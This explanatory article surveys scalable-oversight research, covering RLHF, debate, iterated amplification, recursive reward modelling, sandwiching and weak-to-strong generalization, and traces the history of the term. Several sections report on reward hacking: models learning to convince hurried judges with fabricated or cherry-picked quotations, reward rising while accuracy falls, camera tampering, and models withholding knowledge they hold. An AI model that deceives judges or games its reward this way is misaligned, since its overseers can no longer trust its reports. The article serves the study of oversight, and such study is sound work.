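# "Scalable oversight" as a shared name for debate, amplification, recursive reward modelling, sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalization

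## Why people cannot check some AI outputs

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate alone, and also the name for research on that problem. The supervisor may be a person or another AI system. Outputs can be hard to evaluate for ordinary reasons, such as when a program has too many parts to test or a summary covers documents that nobody has time to read.

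Five research programmes have come to share the name "scalable oversight" since it appeared in 2016. Iterated amplification trains a model to imitate a person who answers hard questions by splitting them up with the model's help, then repeats the process with the improved model. Debate has two models argue against each other before a weaker judge. Recursive reward modelling uses models already trained on human feedback to help people evaluate the next, harder task. Sandwiching is an experimental design in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that knows more than they do, while experts only check the result. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and outperforms that supervisor. The background to all five is developers' use of human judgments to train language models.

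### How a judge's preferences train a model

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number that rates the action, and adjusts to earn higher numbers. In a game, the number is easy to calculate because the rules determine who won. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, nobody can write a formula for what people want from a language model, so developers ask people to compare outputs and have a model learn the formula from the comparisons. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

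*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's requests. Next, the model produces two outputs for the same prompt, and a judge picks the better one. The judge is the person or weaker model whose verdict decides which answers earn a reward. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which outputs a judge would prefer. In the last step, the reward model replaces the judge and scores the language model's outputs, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

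The usual reward model gives every output a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a prediction about the judge:

P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds. If A leads by 2, the judge should pick A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that judges actually made. The language model then maximises

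average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where β sets the price of drifting away from the model's earlier behaviour. The penalty is there for a reason. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, explain that strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and there the scores stop tracking quality.

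Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human with an AI judge, which supplies the preferences or scores the outputs directly. The rest of the training process stays much the same.

### A question about a story nobody has time to read

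RLHF and RLAIF both need a judge who can tell a good answer from a bad one. For example, the judge might have to assess answers to a multiple-choice question about a science-fiction story, such as "Why did Syme accept the mission with Tate?"

- (A) He needed to get back to Earth.
- (B) He thought he would pick up a reward on the way.
- (C) He had respect for Tate.
- (D) He had no plans in life and leapt at an adventure.

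A careful reader of the story can find out that the correct answer is (B). A judge who has only three minutes, or who can't read the story, mostly has to rely on what a model says about it.

The question comes from QuALITY, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. *L-Eval* (2023), a later collection of tests on long texts, reprints it. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built QuALITY so that skimming would often fail. They hired 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, to read whole texts of up to 6,000 words and write questions with four options each. Three to five other people then read each text without a time limit and answered the questions. A separate group of five had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. The dataset has 6,737 questions on 381 texts, mostly older science fiction. On half of the questions,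 most of the hurried readers answered wrongly.

The official answer to each question is the majority vote of its writer and the people who read without a time limit. Researchers use this answer as the ground truth, meaning that they treat it as correct, hide it from the judge and score the experiment against it. It can be wrong. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers, with three readers per question, the majority matched the official answer 93.5% of the time. But the official answer is far more reliable than a judge working under a time limit, which is enough for most experiments.

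### When the judge rewards the wrong answer

Suppose a model answers (D) and supports it with a quotation that appears nowhere in the story. A judge with time to search the text would reject the quotation, but a hurried judge may find it persuasive. The reward model then learns to give confident quotations high scores, and further training produces more of them. This is called reward hacking, where a model raises its reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

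Wang and colleagues describe reward hacking with two quantities, the reward developers want and the proxy they train on. Hacking occurs when optimisation raises the proxy while the intended reward falls. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person rates it as correct, and what the reward model predicts. The extra quantity matters a good deal for scalable oversight. Collecting more comparisons from the same person should help if the reward model mispredicts that person's ratings, but if the person is wrong about the answer, it only trains the reward model to reproduce their mistakes more faithfully.

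Wen and colleagues had a small open model, LLaMA-2-7B, answer QuALITY questions by choosing between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then arguing for its choice. They trained it with RLHF against two different reward models, one learned from general chat preferences and the other from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions. They ran a parallel experiment on programming problems, where the reward came from two simple tests that imitated how people check code. Then they paid human judges to evaluate outputs from before and after training, with a bonus for accuracy and a limit of three minutes per QuALITY question or ten per program.

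| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

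Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the second row, the judges were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They had not become less diligent, since on QuALITY they used their full three minutes both before and after training. But the model's arguments became more consistent and came with better fabricated or cherry-picked evidence. When the researchers trained on true correctness instead, the model improved at the task, and its remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

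This study shows that ordinary training can make a model better at convincing its judge without making it better at the task, even when nobody is trying to produce deception. The figures don't show how fast a careful expert would go wrong, because the model was small and the judges started out weak, with error rates above 40% on a two-way choice.

AI judges have the same problem. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. Under plain RLAIF, the reward kept rising while accuracy on held-out problems peaked at about 73% and then declined. The researchers could see the decline only because they had the correct answers. On a task without known answers, a developer would have seen only the rising reward and continued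 training.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are consistent but more biased. The distinction is useful because random errors tend to average out, whereas a model can learn to exploit systematic ones. Still, the results from Wen and colleagues suggest that human judges in a hurry also make many systematic errors.

### When the model knows the answer and does not report it

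In that QuALITY experiment, a small model may have misread the story and learned to sound sure. The result doesn't require the model to have had the right answer and withheld it. A separate failure occurs when the model contains the information but its output doesn't convey it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the standard illustration. A model predicts what security cameras will show, and a planner picks actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has information about the tampering, in the sense that its forecast depends on it, but people see only footage that looks good. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of training a model to report such information when asked.

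Correct feedback may not be enough to make an AI system honest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rain and wind. The developers can check its answers about those measurements, but not its answers about sunshine, which the reports leave out. Suppose one system always gives its own best estimate, while another gives whatever answer the evaluators would mark as true. The two give the same answers to every question the developers can check correctly, so the reward can't favour either. The researchers use this kind of reasoning to prove that no training strategy that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest one, even if all the feedback is correct.

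That theorem is only about certainty. It doesn't show that dishonest systems are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internals as well as its outputs.

A released model can contain a fact and still usually give a different answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studied models in the Qwen3 family, whose Chinese developer trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, the models often gave false answers, but occasionally they gave correct ones, in enough detail that lucky guessing is an unlikely explanation. The study doesn't show how often ordinary feedback produces the same result, because the suppression was deliberate and the researchers picked questions on which one of the models did badly.

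In the Syme case, a capable model that has read the whole story might represent that Syme was after a reward, yet answer (C) because hurried readers tend to approve of noble motives. A judge with more time would catch the invented quotation supporting (D), but extra time alone wouldn't guarantee that the model answers (B) in the many cases no judge will check.

### Stand-ins for a model beyond its judges

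Researchers worry most about a model that outperforms every available judge, but this case is hard to study experimentally. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) observed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that no system yet exceeded human abilities broadly. Even with such a system, researchers could not score an experiment if no person could establish the right answers. They therefore use questions with known answers and put the judge at a disadvantage in one of three ways.

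One way to create the gap is to hide information. The models read Syme's story and the judge doesn't, so the judge depends on their arguments and perhaps on the passages they quote. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, note that several debate experiments did this. It is easy to do and the gap can be large, though a judge can answer some questions without the story. The best model that Pang and colleagues tested in 2021 scored 43.3% from the questions and options alone, where guessing would give 25%. The bigger worry is that the judge lacks only access to the story. One well-chosen quotation could settle the Syme question for a judge who would have understood the story anyway, whereas someone checking a very hard proof can have every line on the page and still not follow it.

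Researchers can also use a weaker model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues chose this because a developer might plausibly use its previous model to help train the next one. The judge is then less able than the other model, but the gap can be narrow. Their judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems alone, while the stronger model reached about 77% even when trained directly on the correct answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also test a setup in which the arguing model has a calculator and the judge does not.

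The third stand-in is people without the relevant expertise. Bowman and colleagues used questions from professional and academic exams, and QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit on stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. These judges have real human weaknesses, which a small language model may not share. The QuALITY judges are only loosely non-experts, because they lack time and the questions are meant for any college-educated reader.

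All of these designs need a ground truth, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues warn that a method might work well only in domains that have one. They also point out that in experiments like theirs, researchers instruct models to make the misleading arguments. A model that misleads because training rewarded it for misleading might do so differently.

### Whether the five programmes study one thing

Researchers don't agree on how the five relate to each other. Kenton and colleagues treat sandwiching as a way to test any of the other four, and they list weak-to-strong generalization among the proposals for scalable oversight. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues instead treat scalable oversight as one approach to weak-to-strong generalization. They also distinguish methods for training a model to be honest from methods for detecting when a trained model says something false, though the same debate transcript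 could serve both purposes.

If the five programmes that share the name "scalable oversight" study the same thing, researchers should be able to measure them on a common scale, and a result in one should change what they expect from the others. Otherwise, success in helping a hurried judge see that Syme wanted the reward may be very little evidence of whether a model would report it unprompted.

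## How one name came to cover five research programmes

Amodei, Olah and colleagues introduced the name "scalable oversight" in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They used it for a shortage of feedback and assumed that the feedback itself was correct. The paper listed scalable oversight as one of five practical problems that could lead machine learning systems to cause accidents, along with harmful side effects, reward hacking, dangerous exploration, and environments that differ from the one used in training.

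The running example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, because somebody probably wants it back. It could settle any doubtful case by asking the people who work there, but they don't have time to answer questions all day. The problem was how to make the robot behave well when it can ask only occasionally.

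### Correct feedback in short supply

Amodei and colleagues suggested studying this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent should do well on every attempt at a task but sees its reward on only a small fraction of them. An agent that learned only from the attempts with a visible reward would learn very slowly. The challenge was to learn from the other attempts too, ideally almost as fast as if every reward were visible. The simplest experiment they proposed was balancing a pole on a moving cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of attempts. A harder version used Atari games and let the agent choose when to request its score.

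Much of the work would go into finding easily checked signs that predict the hard-to-measure reward. If the robot's real reward comes from a detailed inspection, it might learn that a person's answer to "is the room clean?" is a good substitute, and later that visible dirt is even easier to check. These signs can mislead, since a robot that hides the mess under a rug leaves no visible dirt. But occasional inspections would find the hidden mess, so the robot would have a reason to keep the signs accurate.

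"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made two other suggestions. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a top-level agent delegates parts of the task to other agents and rewards them itself. In distant supervision, people give general hints or statistics about a system's decisions instead of judging each one.

All of this depends on the inspection being right. In the 2016 problem, a developer can get more correct rewards by paying for more inspections. "Scalable oversight" now refers to a problem in which the judge makes systematic errors, which more verdicts from the same judge don't remove.

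The question about Syme's mission could pose either problem. Suppose a developer can afford to have a careful reader check only one answer in ten. The verdicts are then scarce but reliable, as in 2016. The developer could instead pay a judge to spend three minutes on every answer, but that judge would get many of them wrong. The two problems differ most when no careful reader is available at any price. For the cleaning robot, the ideal measure was how happy a user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail", which only works if a few hours are enough to judge the result.

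Other researchers used the name in its 2016 sense for several years. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, addressed the other four problems on the list. It also noted that OpenAI Gym, a public collection of reinforcement learning tasks, included a few on scalable oversight, all about balancing a pole. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, still presented scalable oversight as one of the five problems from 2016.

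### What the founders called their own problem

By then, researchers had proposed most of the methods now associated with the name. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate in May 2018. By November, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) had introduced iterated amplification, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) had introduced recursive reward modelling. Sandwiching comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2021 blog post *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) added the most recent of the five.

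| Programme | How its founders described the problem | Their use of "scalable oversight" |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Tasks "too complicated for a human to directly judge" | None |
| Iterated amplification (2018) | Tasks "beyond human scale" | None |
| Recursive reward modelling (2018) | "The agent alignment problem" | For the 2016 problem, which they considered narrower than their own |
| Sandwiching (2021) | "Aligning narrowly superhuman models" | Not as a name for the proposal |
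| Weak-to-strong generalization (2023) | "Superalignment", or how weak supervisors can control much smarter models | For other methods, which they contrasted with their own |

None of the founders put their own method forward as scalable oversight. Other researchers grouped the methods under that name afterwards.

The 2018 papers treat the shortage of feedback as a side issue. Irving and colleagues remarked that human time is expensive and proposed training a model to predict the judge's verdicts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei trained a model to imitate the human expert's part of the work, so that they could consult the expert less often. Leike and colleagues put the amount of feedback first in a list of five challenges. All three groups worried more that a person might be unable to judge the work at all, for example if the task were managing the security of a large computer network or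 introducing a new gene into an ecosystem.

Leike and colleagues also used "scalable" differently. They wanted methods that would keep working as AI systems improved, up to superhuman performance in a wide variety of domains. In 2016 the word had referred to volume, because a few inspections had to cover a great many actions. Cotra later asked for both kinds of scalability, and wanted researchers to show that the human work wouldn't have to grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each piece of work took 10 or 100 times longer to evaluate.

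"Informed oversight" was arguably a better name, and it was already available. It appeared in another 2016 list of research problems, by Taylor and colleagues, and meant building systems that help explain outcomes. Leike and colleagues singled it out as one of the problems closest to their own approach.

The 2018 groups had no common name for their methods, but they knew the methods were related. Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and devoted a section of their paper to how nearly equivalent the two are. They ended by observing that two such proposals probably meant there were more, and encouraged readers to look for them. Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as an instance of iterated amplification. Cotra expected that the non-experts in a sandwiching experiment would need some mixture of these ideas. They might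 use models trained to help them judge, split a problem among many people, or have a model explain itself in simpler terms.

### The 2022 list

Bowman and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, applied the 2016 term "scalable oversight" to this family of methods. They defined it as the ability to supervise models reliably, and to keep doing so after the models reach broadly human-level performance. They credited the term to Amodei and colleagues, but used "scalable" in a sense much closer to that of the recursive reward modelling paper. They also wanted methods that would work when a model deliberately misleads its supervisors. The office robot in the 2016 paper might hide a mess, but it did not pose that problem.

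They set out a research agenda based on sandwiching and listed four kinds of technique that such experiments could test:

- In plain interaction, a person questions an AI assistant in ordinary conversation. A hurried judge of the Syme question could ask it in several ways and distrust an answer that kept changing.
- In debate, one model plays both sides.
- In market-making, which Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020, a single model keeps producing whatever argument would change the judge's belief the most. The aim is to get the benefits of debate without encouraging the model to plan many moves ahead.
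- Self-critique, amplification and recursive reward modelling form a single family. People train a model with the help of a critic, which is a model that points out flaws in an answer, and they train the critic in the same way.

The last entry fits only loosely, as Bowman and colleagues acknowledged. It describes recursive reward modelling well, but in the original version of amplification the person builds an answer from smaller ones and nobody criticises the result. A year later, Burns and colleagues instead grouped debate with critiques, and amplification with recursive reward modelling as ways of breaking a problem into simpler ones.

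The 2022 list omits sandwiching because sandwiching is a way to test the methods on the list. Counting it as a fifth programme alongside debate and amplification therefore mixes an evaluation technique with the methods it evaluates.

Whether weak-to-strong generalization counts as scalable oversight depends on the definition. Bowman and colleagues included any technique for reliably using or training a model that is more capable than its operators but not reliably aligned with their goals. This definition is broad enough to cover ordinary conversation with a chatbot, and it would cover weak-to-strong generalization if the method became reliable. Burns and colleagues used the term more narrowly, for techniques that improve people's ability to supervise models. They put weak-to-strong generalization outside the category because they wanted to get good behaviour from a model even where human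 supervision remains poor. But they noted that their set-up resembles sandwiching and that researchers could use it to compare scalable oversight methods with methods like theirs.

Later researchers often ignored that boundary. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined several weak models to produce better training labels for a strong one. They cite a paper titled "Improving weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight and ensemble learning", which uses scalable oversight as part of a weak-to-strong method. Kenton and colleagues (2026) counted weak-to-strong generalization as a form of scalable oversight.

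### Laboratories, governments and money

Large organisations came to support the methods, but often under other names. Anthropic came closest to adopting "scalable oversight" as a heading for its work, since the 2022 agenda used the term throughout and nearly all of its more than forty authors worked at the company. At OpenAI, Burns and colleagues belonged to the Superalignment Generalization team. They used "superalignment" to mean the whole challenge of aligning superhuman models, and scalable oversight was one group of approaches to it.

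Debate spread to other institutions partly because Geoffrey Irving kept working on it. He proposed it at OpenAI in 2018 and later moved to Google DeepMind, where he helped revise the original theory in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). That paper introduces the problem in almost the same words as in 2018, as tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Irving also co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might use debate in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The 2025 paper cites a research agenda that the UK government's AI Security Institute published in the same month.

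Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources also funded research on debate, including *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The acknowledgements describe the wider effort as research into "AI alignment tools and techniques". The funding isn't evidence that the name "scalable oversight" influenced the government's decision to support debate.

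When Cotra proposed sandwiching, she worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, but she warned readers that the organisation was very uncertain whether to prioritise this kind of research and was not seeking applications. She guessed that spending on human demonstrations and feedback across the AI industry might reach hundreds of millions of dollars a year, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. She expected little of the larger sum to go towards supervising models that know more than their supervisors.

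### Whether the name changed what people worked on

The shared name could have attracted researchers and funding to the problem, or it could have just labelled work that the same few people would have done anyway. Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling were all four years old when Bowman and colleagues listed them as scalable oversight, and sandwiching was a year old, so this use of the name probably did not inspire them. The 2016 sense of the name could have, but the only one of the teams behind them known to have discussed that sense thought it too narrow.

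The fate of the original research plan also suggests that the name did not direct people's efforts, because the projects first proposed under it did not do well under it. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, hierarchical reinforcement learning and distant supervision are all missing from the 2022 list. Another of the 2016 suggestions, training a model to predict the reward, became a routine part of RLHF, but Bowman and colleagues treat RLHF as the existing technique that scalable oversight has to improve on. Researchers seem to have made progress on the shortage of feedback and then reused the name for the problem that remained.

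The same people also appear again and again in the author lists and acknowledgements:

| Researcher | Co-wrote | Helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | The 2016 problem list, debate, amplification | Recursive reward modelling, sandwiching |
| Dario Amodei | The 2016 problem list, debate, amplification, the 2022 list | Recursive reward modelling |
| Chris Olah | The 2016 problem list, the 2022 list | Debate |
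| Jan Leike | Recursive reward modelling, weak-to-strong generalization | Debate |
| Geoffrey Irving | Debate | Recursive reward modelling |
| Jared Kaplan | The 2022 list | Sandwiching |

Evan Hubinger, who proposed market-making, also commented on a draft of Cotra's post. These contacts explain how the ideas spread without a common name. Kaplan, for instance, read the sandwiching proposal before its publication and later ran the first sandwiching experiment with his colleagues at Anthropic.

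Christiano led a 2020 project at OpenAI that trained a model to summarise Reddit posts from human feedback. Cotra thought it reasonably likely that without him nobody would have published a comparable study for another year or so. Someone at OpenAI commented on her post that the company was already doing similar work, "largely thanks to Paul's influence". Cotra says her conversations with Christiano shaped her thinking, so she is not a neutral witness, but she was close enough to the work to have an informed opinion.

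Better models mattered too. According to Cotra, until about 2019 researchers had almost no access to models that could outdo people at tasks without a clear measure of success, such as giving advice. Irving and colleagues had to test debate on images of handwritten digits because dialogue models were still too weak to argue in ordinary language, and a better name in 2018 would not have made natural-language experiments possible any sooner.

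The best argument that names matter also comes from Cotra. She wanted a "tagline" for this kind of research and considered "get language models to answer questions honestly". She decided against it, partly because it would exclude useful projects, such as having people who can't code train a model that can. She also feared that it would draw people towards lies that are easy to detect, and away from cases where the model knows more than they do. She wanted the field to have room for many newcomers, and thought a good software engineer could retrain and start contributing within 6 to 12 months if more organisations offered the jobs. If she was right, a broad name like "scalable oversight" could have affected who joined the field and which projects they considered part of it, though nobody has measured such an effect.

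The name probably did more to encourage comparisons than to produce new methods. In 2018, debate and amplification had separate tests, and recursive reward modelling was a proposal without an experiment. The 2022 list presented them as competing answers to one question, all of which researchers could test with the same experimental design. A year later, Burns and colleagues promoted their set-up as a way to compare approaches, even though they didn't count their own method as scalable oversight.

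The evidence would be more convincing if a group with no ties to these researchers took up a method because it was on the list. Agrawal and colleagues may come close to being such a group, since their funders include the US National Science Foundation, the military research agency DARPA and companies such as Adobe. But they took up weak-to-strong generalization, which wasn't on the list and already had its own name.

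## Answering hard questions by splitting them up (amplification)

Iterated amplification starts from the idea that a person with help can answer harder questions than the same person alone. *Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a research organisation that tested the idea with people, illustrates it with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes to work on something, but you can hand up to 100 pieces of it to fast copies of yourself, who get 15 minutes each and reply instantly from your point of view. If each copy also gets 100 assistants, up to 10,101 people can work on the problem, each for no more than 15 minutes.

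Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018 to train a model to stand in for the whole team. They write H for the human expert, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the human working with several copies of the model. X learns to imitate Amplify^H(X), and the human then works with copies of the improved X:

X₁ ≈ Amplify^H(X₀), X₂ ≈ Amplify^H(X₁), X₃ ≈ Amplify^H(X₂), …

Each step adds another layer of assistants, so the final model should approximate a team whose size grows exponentially with the number of steps. In practice X changes continuously, but the process is easier to follow when described as separate rounds.

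### Four rounds on the Syme question

Suppose developers want a model that can explain why Syme, a character in a story, accepted the mission with Tate. The model reads the whole story, but the person training it only has time to read a few scattered paragraphs.

1. At first the model's answers are random. The person ignores them and answers questions that one paragraph can settle, such as "Does Syme mention money here?" The model learns to copy these answers.
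2. The person takes a question about a whole scene, "Does Syme expect payment?", and splits it into questions about paragraphs. Copies of the model answer those and the person combines the results. The model learns to give the combined answer directly.
3. The person asks what Syme hoped to gain from the mission, and splits that into questions about scenes.
4. The person takes the original question and checks each option separately. Was Syme trying to get back to Earth? Did he expect a reward? Did he respect Tate? Did he have any plans of his own? If the answers favour the reward, the person chooses (B), and the model learns to choose (B) by itself.

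Nobody ever gives the person or the model the official answer, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits the question and combines the parts. AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, learns in a similar loop. It searches ahead to find better moves than its neural network would pick immediately, then trains the network on the results. But AlphaZero can use the rules of the game to find out who won, while amplification has no such outside check.

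Most of the training examples come from a second model that predicts which subquestions the person would ask and how they would combine the answers. The finished model answers without splitting the question and may work in a completely different way from the person who trained it. Christiano and colleagues wanted this flexibility because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be very inefficient, but it means nobody can check the model's answer by following the steps. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version "imitative amplification" and combines it with intermittent oversight, in which the person, with the model's help, also oversees the model during training.

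### Five puzzles with a program in place of the person

In the 2018 experiments, a short program took the place of the human expert, splitting mathematical puzzles into smaller questions and combining the answers. One puzzle amounts to 64 numbered seats and a rule that moves the occupant of each seat to another. To find where the person in seat 5 ends up after 20 moves, the program first queries the model for their seat after 10 moves. If the answer is seat 31, the program queries the model for where someone who starts in seat 31 is after 10 moves, and returns that answer.

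| Puzzle | How the program split it | Times the program ran in training |
|---|---|---|
| Find an item's position after many moves | Do half the moves, then the other half | 7,000 |
| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Look up the definition, then find the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern with blanks | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
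| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point closer to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first point on the route and measure from there | 24,000 |

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the same kind of model trains on correct answers. Models trained with amplification learned to solve all five puzzles, at worst modestly more slowly. Amplification needed about twice as much computation per question, but supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, more than an expert could supply by hand.

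This is good evidence that the training loop can work. The loop could easily have been unstable, because the model learns from a target built partly out of its own answers. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real questions. They chose puzzles with a known way of splitting them, and the program received the correct answer whenever it needed a basic fact, such as where a single move leads.

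### Programmers in relay and judges who see one step

Ought tested the human side without training a model. Its term "factored cognition" means breaking thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks.

In late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve mathematical programming problems in relay. Each had ten minutes before passing their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that the volunteers started 40 problems and solved four, after a total of 48 hours of work. One person alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The longest chain had 41 players and failed, probably because of a mistake in one line of code that nobody had time to find.

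One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Goldhaber and Evans didn't think the results supported much of a conclusion because the players were inexperienced and few of them worked on each problem. The relay also differs from amplification in that players worked one after another on the whole problem instead of answering separate subquestions.

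Ought (2020) came closer with an experiment on film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. If any step looked weak, the method rejected the whole claim.

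Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the most favourable settings, the method classified 69% of 49 claims correctly. It accepted one of the 25 false claims and 10 of the 24 true ones. Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the results depended heavily on how Ought combined their estimates.

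The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the reviewer meant immature adults. Evidence of their real age was scattered across the review and hard to fit into a short quotation. In other cases the steps were still too complicated, and judges overlooked a gap between the smaller claims and the main one.

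### Summaries of whole books

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried splitting up a much larger task. They trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, each of which took paid labellers over 12 hours to read.

A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. At each level, labellers wrote example summaries and chose the better of two that the model had written. The researchers trained the model on the examples, then trained it further on the choices with RLHF. A labeller working near the top level read only the summaries from the level below, so the job took 10 to 15 minutes.

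Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020, none of which had been in the training data. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the model's summaries scored much lower on average and often read like lists of events.

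More training near the top of the tree didn't help. A model trained only on the opening part of each book did about as well as one trained at every level, and the last model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before it. The researchers had several possible explanations but couldn't settle on one.

Wu and colleagues present this project as both an instance of iterated amplification, with a fixed way of splitting the task, and a form of recursive reward modelling, because the lower summaries help people evaluate the higher ones. Both descriptions are fair, so the result doesn't favour one programme over the other and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence for each. It is incomplete evidence for amplification because the model didn't learn how to split the task and the researchers never trained a single model to go straight from book to summary.

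They also called their work an approach to scalable oversight, a year before Bowman and colleagues published their list. The team was managed by Christiano and Leike, who hadn't used the name for their own methods in 2018. So the wider use of the name had begun at OpenAI by 2021.

### Whether hard judgments come apart

Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is only that a person can coordinate several copies of the model to do better than one copy. The team doesn't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work in sequence, so that later questions build on earlier answers.

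Scalable oversight needs more than a small improvement, though. The person has to be able to judge each part without understanding the whole, even as the questions get harder.

Some questions may not split that way. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues expected similar trouble with mystery novels, where a detail may not matter until much later, and with themes that build up slowly. If Syme's interest in a reward emerged from a dozen faint hints, the answer for each paragraph might be "no", and the person combining these correct answers would reach a wrong one.

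Wu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by giving the model summaries of what came before each passage. They also suggested that labellers could go back to the original text when the summaries were confusing. A model could also learn to choose better subquestions. If a late scene made money look important, it could return to the earlier scenes and ask about money. That helps with the mystery novel as long as someone thinks of the right question, but it helps less with faint hints because nothing prompts anyone to look for them. Wu and colleagues left open which tasks split well.

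Another objection is that errors compound. If each of 200 passage summaries had a 99% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the chance that all 200 were sound would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This overstates the danger for summaries, since many errors in summarizing a novel would be harmless, but a single bad step can make a long proof fail. Wu and colleagues saw errors accumulate. Labellers rated the summaries of full books lower than those at any single stage. They also disagreed more about which of two summaries was better when the summaries they worked from were less coherent.

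A person can catch some errors by comparing answers. In the 2018 experiments, the program returned a question mark when the model's answers contradicted each other. Asking several copies of the model the same question would also catch some mistakes, but not those that all the copies make. Better training on the lowest-level tasks may help, since Wu and colleagues generally found that more training on passages improved the summaries one level up.

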